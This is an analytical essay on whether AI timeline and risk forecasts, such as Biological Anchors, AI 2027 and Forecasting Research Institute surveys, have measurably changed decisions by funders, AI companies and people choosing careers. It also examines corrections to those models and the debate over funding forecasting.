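Another commenter said that AI companies pay the institute for forecasts to use in safety planning. This suggests that the companies expect the forecasts to be useful, though they might also buy them to look careful. One critic thought the companies would have behaved the same way without the institute. Another suspected that the institute had made the companies' policies worse, because the experienced forecasters in its 2022 tournament thought AI very unlikely to cause human extinction. The chief executive answered that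 the institute's work in this area has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which those forecasters and subject experts have tended to agree. That agreement weakens the objection that the institute relied on the wrong people, but it doesn't show that the policies improved.

One of the institute's public studies, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, suggests what its advice might contain. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. These are the median expert's estimates for 2028.

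| Situation | Chance of such an epidemic in the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI companies' safeguards and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards and screening together reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%. Since each epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, they would prevent over 850 expected deaths a year, which a government could compare with the cost. A company would find the combined figure harder to use, because it can protect its own models against misuse but can't require DNA suppliers to screen their customers. It needs to know how much its own safeguards would reduce the risk.

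The forecasters were much less helpful about timing. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A company that used their dates to schedule its safeguards would have been at least five years late. It would have done better to test its models and apply the conditional estimate, which would have put the risk at perhaps five times the baseline and given it a reason to act immediately.

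AI companies usually explain particular safety decisions by citing tests. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes trials of whether Claude Opus 4 could help people acquire biological weapons. The company could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, so it released the model with them. OpenAI acted on even less certain evidence. It announced in *ChatGPT agent* that it would treat the system as having high biological and chemical capability and activate the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence of the danger.

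A company that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger has a very low switching point, so a forecast would change its choice only if it made the company almost certain that the model was safe. Forecasts could matter more when a company decides which capabilities should require safeguards, because a test can show that a model helps people make a virus without showing how many attacks to expect. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a simple quantitative model that converts test results into a yearly probability of an epidemic, using historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. If the institute has influenced scaling policies, it probably did so on this kind of question.

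Companies can also use test results to persuade others. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had hoped to use evidence of dangerous capabilities to convince other companies and governments to act.

A forecast clearly affected one of Anthropic's published conclusions, but it came from the company's own employees. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of automating research and development. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. They were asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

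This is the best-documented company case because both the decision and the evidence are public. Anthropic's argument would have failed if most of the staff had said yes, so outsiders can also see roughly what effect the opposite answer would have had. But 16 people is a small sample, and they were judging their own employer's product.

Amodei's forecasts may matter more than any of this. The institute's chief executive says that Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027 informs much of Anthropic's work and policy outreach, which would be unsurprising, since Amodei runs the company. But it would be very hard to separate the effect of his forecast from that of his plans, because someone who intends to build such a system by 2027 has good reason to predict it. Marcus similarly considers *AI 2027* practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors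 will pay more for a company that seems close to AGI.

### People who changed careers

80,000 Hours, which has advised many people interested in AI safety, made the clearest change of direction. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would focus its new work on helping the transition to AGI go well. According to *80 000 Hours pivots to AI*, a reader's response, roughly 80% of its new podcasts and other content would be about AGI.

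It gave three reasons: AGI could arrive much sooner than most 80,000 Hours staff would have predicted five years earlier, there was a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were fixed, and the organisation was in a good position to help people do that. It supported the first with an analysis of the resources going into AI and the speed of recent progress. The timeline therefore mattered, but anyone who had watched AI improve since 2020 might have reached a similar view without a model.

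The announcement also shows part of what 80,000 Hours would have done without the change. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, and its careers advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk. The podcast and the website's articles still covered many subjects, so the change affected them more. The organisation also expected to do little or no research into careers outside AI. If AI timelines turn out to be long, much of the loss will be the advice it didn't produce on subjects such as nuclear weapons and animal welfare.

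The original announcement of the strategy in March 2025 described AGI as plausible "by 2030". After January 2026, 80,000 Hours corrected this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now considered AGI more likely to arrive in 2030–2035 than before 2030, but it kept the strategy.

This could be reasonable, because an organisation that would focus on AGI if it were likely before 2040 should ignore a change in the forecast from 2029 to 2033. 80,000 Hours argued in a podcast episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), that even long timelines are short for planning purposes. But if almost any plausible timeline supports the strategy, further forecasts have little value for this decision. 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but gave no date or probability. A reader, untanglerfish, suggested that it commit in advance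 to returning to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount or AI systems failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. With such a commitment, outsiders could tell whether the strategy still depended on the forecast.

It is much harder to say how many individuals have changed their plans because of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that forecasts of AI timelines and risk have had major effects on career decisions, but his examples are forecasts that people have heard about, and he doesn't say how many people switched careers. Someone who left a job to work on AI safety in 2026 may have watched a video based on *AI 2027*, heard Amodei's prediction and seen an AI system do a week of their own work, and might not know which of these persuaded them. Kokotajlo forecast AI's future as part of his job at OpenAI. He told the Senate that he resigned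 partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely, and he didn't mention a date for AGI.

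## Does a model's influence follow its accuracy?

If a model guides a funder's choices, a large enough correction to it should lead the funder to reconsider them, whereas a model that only persuades could keep its influence after a correction. Bio Anchors and *AI 2027* have both had large corrections on known dates, so researchers can look at what their users did next, though only users who knew about the errors could have responded to them.

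### What Biological Anchors got wrong

In 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, checked Bio Anchors against five years of data that Cotra didn't have. He drew on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compares the inputs of Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective compute, the key quantity, is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The table shows how many times larger each quantity becomes in a year. The other two expected values imply the 2.8.

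| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Their forecasts about algorithms account for about three-quarters of the total error, measured on a logarithmic scale because the quantities multiply.

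A rough calculation shows what this does to the date. Alexander describes the forecast as a matter of crossing about twelve factors of ten. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that takes 21.6 years from 2020, which gives 2042. At 10.7-fold growth it takes 11.7 years, which gives 2032. Correcting only the algorithms gives 2033. (Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because she expected the trends to level off.)

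Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's figures. Faster growth alone moves the model's central date for automating the whole economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. Getting to 2030 also requires a much lower estimate of the computation needed, which depends on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Alexander's claim that fixing algorithmic progress alone would have brought Bio Anchors "very close" is therefore somewhat generous.

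Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who trained six image-recognition systems and measured how much computation each needed to match a system from 2012. The computation needed halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can't directly optimise a transformative system that nobody has built yet.

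The measured growth amounts to a halving every seven or eight months, so Cotra's adjustment was in the wrong direction. But it accounts for only about 30% of the error in this input, because the 16-month figure was already too slow. Alexander's explanation is that image recognition was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available gains, while the frontier of AI still had a lot of room for improvement.

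At least two critics noticed the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had focused on the wrong things, and cited the algorithm forecast as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and correctly guessed that algorithms were improving faster than she assumed. He also thought the model's forecast was too certain because it used single values for its most important inputs.

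Yudkowsky had argued for an earlier date without a comparable calculation. He reasoned that either existing methods would work sooner than Cotra expected or researchers would find a new one before the 2050s. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right, although no new method has been needed so far. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge of timeline models, but here he concedes a point to a critic of the approach he favours.

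At Open Philanthropy, the less accurate forecast had more influence, since Karnofsky based his own forecasts mainly on Cotra's framework. He wasn't necessarily careless, because nobody could score either forecast in 2021. He had to judge them by their reasoning, and Cotra had set hers out in enough detail for others to find the mistake.

### Did grants change after the corrections?

The table compares the main corrections to Bio Anchors with what its most important user was doing at the time.

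| Date | The forecast | Open Philanthropy's grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra shares her draft, with a median of 2050 | AI has been a priority since at least 2016 |
| Summer 2022 | Cotra moves her median to 2040 | No documented response |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT comes out | FTX collapses, and emergency grants follow |
| Early 2023 | Davidson publishes his takeoff model | No documented response |
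| November 2023 | No major correction | The foundation asks for proposals on agent benchmarks |
| 2025 | Crox publishes the report card | No documented response |

No known change in the grants followed a correction to the model, and the benchmark request didn't rely on a new date for AGI.

This is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. Cotra's revision had only a few months to take effect before FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release changed much else. Even a foundation that followed the forecasts exactly might have changed its spending very little. In Cook and Corlouer's spending model, moving the median forecast from 2050 to 2040 raises the best spending rate by only about two percentage points for a problem of medium difficulty. An outsider could easily miss a change that small among the ordinary fluctuations in a large foundation's spending.

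Moving the forecast from 2040 to 2030 would have made a much bigger difference. A funder's response to learning in 2021 that algorithms were improving more than twice as fast as Cotra assumed would have been a good test of whether it was using the model. But by the time Crox published the report card in 2025, many people already expected AGI around 2030 because they had watched AI improve, so the same correction mostly confirmed what they believed.

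### The critique of *AI 2027*

The most detailed criticism of the timeline model published with *AI 2027* appeared within eleven weeks. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), posted on 19 June 2025 by a pseudonymous computational physicist, reports the results of working through the model's code.

The main target was a curve. One variant of the model extends METR's time horizons until AI can handle the work of a superhuman coder, and the forecasters gave 45% of the weight to a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

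4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity in less than four years, however capable AI is at the start. A reader tested this by changing the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The model's median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. Because the model responds so weakly to current AI abilities, an official would have learned little from it about whether those abilities justified an early date.

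titotal also showed that the data couldn't settle which curve was right. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's measurements about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a few months.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the curve by arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. Only a curve that speeds up in this way, the forecasters argued, can get there with a finite amount of effective compute. They said they should have given the curve more than 45% of the weight. Their argument is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but it doesn't show when the bend begins or why each doubling should be 10% faster. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement about this curve among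 the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

Other criticisms led to corrections. In the model, AI increasingly speeds up AI research, from 1.1 times the normal rate at the start to 8.5 times when a superhuman coder arrives. The code calculated the halfway value as √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1. Eli Lifland had meant it to apply this calculation only to the excess over 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9. The error made research at the halfway point about 60% too fast, and fixing it moved the median forecast nine months later.

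All the corrections together, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the time-horizon variant's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

They also admitted that a widely shared graph, which they had used to compare new AI systems with their forecast, showed a simplified curve rather than the model's output. They later found a bug in that curve too. They noted that the new systems would have looked like stronger support for short timelines if the graph had shown the model's central path.

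A fall from 55% to 30% is large enough to reverse a decision. The funder with two options, whose switching point was one-third, would have spent quickly before the correction and slowly after it. Anyone who relied on this variant alone and had a switching point between 30% and 55% should have changed course in the second half of 2025, but no one is known to have said they did.

Sensible readers may not have relied on the model alone. Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out, because he already suspected that the model had missed something. The correction changed less for readers who used his forecast than for those who used the model's output.

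### Who changed their minds

The forecasters themselves did respond. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median forecasts for AGI by date and gives reasons for many of the changes.

| Date | Forecaster | Change in median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | Mainly an argument from the team's own model |
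| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 to end of 2029 | None, though he recommended another researcher's analysis |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 to 2030 | Progress slower than in the scenario |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from the successor model |

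Lifland's revision in July 2025 is the clearest case of a correction changing someone's forecast, though he also gave a second reason for the change. He had built much of the model, understood what the errors meant and had promised to keep publishing his views, so he was about as likely to respond as anyone.

A dated history of forecast revisions helps readers avoid attributing a revision to the wrong cause. Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of events since the scenario was published. According to the forecasters' own history, he made that change in February 2025, two months before publication.

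The critique could hardly have changed the story's date, which had never come from the model. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. The team finished the timeline model later. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the model served mainly to explain the forecasters' reasoning. It helped persuade Kokotajlo of a later date before publication, but the story's title stayed the same.

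Lifland thinks Alexander, who spent much less time on *AI 2027* than the other authors, contributed a great deal to its success by rewriting drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland had given the scenario about a one-in-ten chance of attracting as much attention as it did. Readers who came for the story had little reason to follow an argument about the code. titotal wrote the critique partly because the scenario kept spreading, and suspected that people took it seriously because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous.

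In early 2026, after the AI Futures Project released its successor model, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other outlets reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. The coverage was not a response to titotal. According to the AI Futures Project, several articles compared the year previously considered most likely with the new model's central result, and mistook Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. An official who read only the news would have known that the forecast had changed, but not by how much.

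Events since then have made the original date look better. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's investigation that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

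A badly built model may still give a roughly correct date. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, many people will say that *AI 2027* was right and its critics were wrong. But titotal would still be right that the model's curve reaches infinity from almost any starting point. A funder needs to know whether a model will be reliable for the next decision, and one correct date from a model with known errors is weak evidence of that.

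The November revisions are better evidence that forecasts can change in response to new facts. Mowshowitz found that many people, including some outside the AI Futures Project, were reconsidering their timelines after METR's report. But they were responding to an estimate of what was happening inside an AI company, not to a corrected model. METR's estimate was also very uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

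titotal's strongest practical objection was to people who based life decisions on models like this one. The AI Futures Project replied that nobody can avoid the question. Someone who decides to attend law school because AGI is too speculative to consider is acting as if it were far away, and someone who avoids all long commitments is acting as if it were close. The forecasters argued that intuition combined with a flawed model is better than intuition alone. That is plausible when people discount the model for its flaws, as Lifland did. But someone who sees a precise-looking graph and gives it too much weight could choose worse than they would have by intuition.

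### Experiments on persuasion

Neither history can show what people would have believed without the model. An experiment can, because the researchers control what each participant sees.

The largest relevant study is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, then joined teams that mixed experts with superforecasters. In the final stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

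The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. In 2022 they could not check forecasts about 2100, so on the long-run questions they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also offered incentives for writing good explanations and persuading others.

After months of argument, the experts and superforecasters had barely moved towards each other. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

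In a smaller follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, more time to examine why they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change their minds. Neither group changed its forecast much during the study. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

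These results count against the idea that a confident number and a long argument are enough to persuade anyone, but they don't show that accurate forecasters are more persuasive. Experts in the tournament gave an average probability of 8.6% to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were far too sceptical, but the experts were closer, and months of discussion with them hadn't brought the superforecasters to the same estimate. When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the early questions, it found no clear link between someone's accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI was. A funder therefore can't use short-run accuracy to decide which group to believe about the risk of extinction.

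Unlike most readers of *AI 2027*, participants in the tournament were also unusually practised at defending their forecasts. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured opinions rather than behaviour, and they didn't compare good forecasts with bad ones.

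Research outside AI has looked more directly at whether worthless numbers influence decisions. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter in an imaginary case. Participants rolled a pair of dice to set the prosecutor's demand, so they could see that the number had nothing to do with the crime. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either 3 or 9. Those who rolled 3 gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled 9 gave about eight.

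An equation can make research seem better to people who can't evaluate it. In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of research summaries, some of which had an added sentence containing a meaningless equation from an unrelated paper. Participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology weren't impressed, but those from other fields tended to rate the summaries with the equation higher.

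The effect doesn't extend to everything that looks scientific. In four experiments, *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2018) found that adding a trivial graph to a claim about a drug did not make people more likely to believe it. The experiments were attempts to repeat an earlier study that had reported such an effect.

Together these studies suggest that a poor AI forecast could influence a busy official who sees only the date, but would have less effect on someone able to check the model. This conclusion extrapolates from studies of shoplifting and research summaries. Researchers could test it more directly with the *AI 2027* corrections, by randomly showing officials either the 55% estimate from the faulty code or the corrected 30%, with or without the story, and asking them to divide a budget. If the story changed how they divided it and the probability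 didn't, that would be strong evidence that the forecast can persuade officials without helping them make better decisions.

### When a forecast changes what it predicts

A forecast's accuracy is harder to judge when people act on it, because their actions can change the outcome. Social scientists call this reflexivity. A forecast can be self-fulfilling, as Moore's law partly was, or self-defeating, as when a warning leads people to prevent the disaster it predicted.

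An invented example shows why a warning that works can look like a bad forecast. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 40% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and that precautions reduce this by half a percentage point for every point in the published probability. If q is the published probability, the actual probability is

0.4 − 0.5q

A forecaster who publishes 40% causes enough precaution to reduce the risk to 20%. Over many such cases the forecaster would look alarmist, having given 40% to something that happens only 20% of the time. To be calibrated, the forecaster has to find the q that equals the actual probability after people react:

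q = 0.4 − 0.5q, so q ≈ 0.27

Publishing 27% would give a slightly better expected Brier score (0.196 instead of 0.20) but would leave the risk of catastrophe at 27% instead of 20%. In this case the more accurate forecast is worse for the world, so a funder who rewarded forecasters only for accuracy would be paying for a less effective warning.

The economist Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that a public election forecast can be accurate even if voters react to it, as long as their reaction has no sudden jumps. Reactions to AI forecasts may well have jumps. For example, a government might ignore any estimate below 30% but impose a moratorium if the estimate is higher. Then there may be no probability the forecaster can publish and still be right.

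*AI 2027* could make its own forecast wrong by influencing policy. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario wasn't a recommendation, but they also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures. If that conversation led governments to slow AI development, the scenario would have had the kind of influence they hoped for, but its dates would be wrong. In 2030, a missed date alone wouldn't show whether the model was wrong or governments had slowed development in response to the scenario.

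Conditional forecasts solve part of this problem. The November 2026 forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a moratorium in 2027 wouldn't count against it. But then nobody could score the forecast if it helped persuade governments to impose a moratorium, which might be its greatest effect, and its measured accuracy would cover only cases where governments hadn't acted on it.

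A better check is to score the inputs that a forecast's readers are least able to change, as Crox's report card did for Bio Anchors. Readers of Bio Anchors may have affected when AGI will arrive, but they could hardly have made algorithms improve by 200% a year instead of 30%, so that error came from the model.

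## Why is there so little evidence?

In April 2026 Marcus Abramovitch published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the essay that drew claims of influence from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Swift Centre. He thought effective altruists had spent close to $100 million and thousands of person-years on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. For other causes he could name results, such as hens living outside cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria. He accepted that a funder might reasonably fund work with a small chance of a huge benefit, but thought it should stop if the benefit doesn't appear. He suspected that the grants continued because forecasting had become part of effective altruist culture, as a game that feels like useful work.

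Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of its influence was confidential and that research with widely spread benefits is hard to evaluate. He thought the fair comparison was with think-tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data. He asked for patience, since the institute was a little over three years old, but admitted that forecasting research still had far less impact than he had long hoped.

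Rosenberg wrote that most attempts to evaluate think-tanks had disappointed him, so forecasting may be no worse documented than similar research, but that doesn't show that either one improves decisions. Abramovitch answered that the institute could estimate how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely its work had made the change. Rosenberg mentioned a simpler measure, the institute's targets for increasing its prominent citations. Citations would show that forecasts reach people, but they measure persuasive value rather than whether decisions improve. When a commenter objected that nobody had shown whether the influence was good or bad, Rosenberg agreed and explained that the institute had mostly shared its case studies with its funders.

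Nearly everyone in the argument had a stake in it. Rosenberg declared his job at the start of his reply, and Abramovitch told him that it's hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. Other defenders worked for forecasting organisations, and one had applied to the institute. Abramovitch argued that his own interest favoured forecasting, because he was a former top forecaster on Manifold and would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. His essay doesn't mention that he also makes grants for animal welfare, which might benefit if donors gave less to forecasting, though he has discussed those grants and his job at Mechanize, an AI company, in other comments.

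The two sides also disagreed about how much money forecasting had received. *Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately*, a reply from 28 April, counts about $50 million from Coefficient Giving over close to a decade. It gives the average as $10 million a year, but the correct figure is about $5 million. Coefficient Giving's spending has grown recently, with its Forecasting Fund giving $15.9 million in 2025, according to a comment on Abramovitch's essay. Abramovitch's total also includes other donors and investments in forecasting companies. Coefficient Giving closed the fund on 30 March, before the essay appeared, but it still makes key forecasting grants through its other funds.

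Abramovitch had asked for examples of decisions that a forecast had changed, and a few commenters offered some. Oliver Habryka runs the forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley. In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he wrote that he had used prediction markets on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating Lighthaven and to decide how many emergency bags to keep there. This is an unusually good example because it names the decision and sets a threshold at which it would change. But no attack has happened, so nobody can tell whether the plan was better than the one he would otherwise have made. Another reader pointed out that traders can't collect their winnings if the world ends, so they have a reason to bet against nuclear war, and the market's probability will tend to be too low. Abramovitch found the example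 interesting but didn't change his mind.

Another commenter thought that research on the difficulty of producing cultured meat had plausibly put millions of dollars to better use, because donors could support cage-free campaigns instead. Someone else doubted that the research had moved people's beliefs in the right direction. Both could agree that the forecasts had changed where money went and still disagree about whether it was better spent.

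### What carries over to AI timeline models

Abramovitch was mostly criticising judgmental forecasting. Eli Lifland, who has worked on both kinds of forecasting, agreed that its record so far isn't great. He was more excited about work like *AI 2027* and Open Philanthropy's research reports, because their main value comes from new ways of thinking about a problem rather than specific numbers. Abramovitch replied that his criticism also applied to *AI 2027*. He expected its predictions to fail and to make AI safety advocates look like the boy who cried wolf.

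Most of the $100 million went to platforms, tools and tournaments, so a funder can't use it to work out what a dollar spent on timeline models has achieved. The harm from gambling and the temptation for traders to interfere with the events they bet on are among the strongest complaints about prediction markets, but they don't apply to models.

Users can also examine and change a published model's assumptions, which they can't do with a bare probability. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* argues that readers can't use published judgmental forecasts to update their own models of the world. AI companies probably have excellent discussions with the forecasters they hire, but outsiders see little of the reasoning. *Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us* argues that building the underlying model is more useful for making decisions than a well-told scenario. If so, the people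 who build a timeline model may gain the most from it, which fits Cotra's account of how her research shaped her grantmaking.

Judgmental forecasters are easier to test than timeline models. Someone who answers a hundred questions about the coming year will have a track record by the end of it, whereas a timeline model mainly predicts a date that may be decades away. Researchers can check the model's inputs sooner, as Crox did for Bio Anchors, but they must still wait to learn whether the model combined them correctly.

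Evidence about how organisations treat judgmental forecasts is relevant to AI models, because almost everything about the user stays the same. A grantmaker who never writes down a plan, or who ignores unwelcome advice, will probably behave the same way whether the forecast comes from a panel or a simulation. Evidence about the accuracy of judgmental forecasts, however, is not relevant to AI models.

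### What each explanation predicts

People in the dispute, and the cases at Open Philanthropy and elsewhere, suggest nine explanations for the lack of evidence. Several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody writes down the default choice | Users credit a forecast but can't show what they would have done without it | Strong |
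| Results arrive late or nobody can observe them | Good evidence for choices that resolve within a year, little for the rest | Mixed |
| Major decisions are few | Individual stories about strategy, but statistics about small grants | Mixed |
| Many inputs share the credit | Users describe the forecast as one influence among several | Strong |
| The details are confidential | People who have seen the private evidence are more convinced than outsiders | Mostly assertions |
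| Neither funders nor modellers gain from a negative finding | Criticism comes mainly from people who don't need the funders' money | Some |
| Organisations resist forecasts that threaten authority | Managers use forecasts that suit them and ignore accurate ones that don't | Some, from practitioners |
| Good plans don't depend on the forecast | Users believe the forecast and keep their plans | Strong for some choices |
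| The models don't help | Organisations that keep proper records find no improvement | None, because nobody has such records |

If managers ignore forecasts, or their plans don't depend on them, even an excellent model won't improve decisions, so there is no benefit to find. But if the explanation is missing defaults, delay, scarce decisions, shared credit, secrecy or incentives, a model could do a lot of good without leaving any public evidence.

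### How a real benefit could go unrecorded

The best-supported explanation is that decision makers don't fully record their default choice, meaning what they would otherwise have done. In the claims about governments, companies and careers, 80,000 Hours came closest to stating its default choice, but did so only in part. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often record predictions about the outcomes of their grants, and so does the EA Animal Welfare Fund, according to a comment on *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, an essay by the Swift Centre's director. But these predictions leave out the default choice.

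Delay can explain the lack of evidence about results, since it may take decades to learn whether a funder was right to spend quickly. It can't explain the lack of evidence about whether forecasting models change decisions, because an observer could see within months that the funder had changed its spending.

Delay does not seem to be the main obstacle, because forecasts that resolve quickly have not produced good evidence either. Lifland helps run a yearly survey in which hundreds of people predict AI benchmark scores and revenue a year ahead. He said it is meant to show how fast AI is moving relative to people's expectations and to identify accurate forecasters, not to produce predictions directly useful for important decisions. He was unsure how much impact the survey had, and thought the decision to run it again in 2026 was borderline. The forecasts that are easiest to score are therefore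 not the ones a funder would most want to act on.

The small number of major decisions also explains only part of the lack of evidence. A foundation may reconsider its whole AI strategy once every few years, which is too seldom for statistical analysis. But it makes many more grants. Cotra approved about 50 in six weeks, and nobody has used grants like these to test a forecast.

Shared credit is a harder problem because better access to the people involved may not solve it. One LessWrong user thought there was about a 70% chance that prediction markets had changed history by influencing the Democrats' switch from Joe Biden to Kamala Harris in 2024. Another user, who had read a book about the switch, reported that the key people seemed oblivious to the markets but very interested in polls. The first user lowered the estimate only to 42%, reasoning that the markets could have influenced junior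 staff whose conversations wouldn't appear in a book.

Research on AI timelines presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. A commenter in an earlier forum discussion guessed that this research had moved more altruistic money in recent years than any other. This is possible, but the donors could also see AI systems improving and hear what other donors thought.

Rosenberg emphasised confidentiality as the explanation, and this is plausible for AI companies and national security officials. It could be tested by showing the private case studies to sceptics, who should become less sceptical if the studies are convincing. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see them. The institute's funders have already seen them, but their behaviour is hard to interpret, since Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund but kept making key grants in the area.

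Eva Vivalt, an economist involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, suggested that forecasters pool the non-public projects they know of and roughly estimate their impact. She was confident that they could think of organisations interested in forecasts whose combined spending exceeds $100 billion a year, but she expected the vast majority of these organisations to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. This is a reason for caution about confidential claims, because a large government department may be interested in forecasts without changing what it does.

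Secrecy is also a poor excuse for a foundation that could publish its own reasoning. *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025), an issue of Nuño Sempere's newsletter, says that the philanthropic grantmakers who funded forecasting never really wrote a strategy piece explaining their thinking. Without one, outsiders can't check whether the grants achieved what the funders hoped.

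Sempere (2026) also provides the most direct evidence about incentives. In April 2026, he wrote in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that he felt "a bit more free to speak" about the programme because a grant related to his newsletter would not be renewed. If one grantee held back to protect a grant, others probably have too, which would make the public record more favourable than their private opinions.

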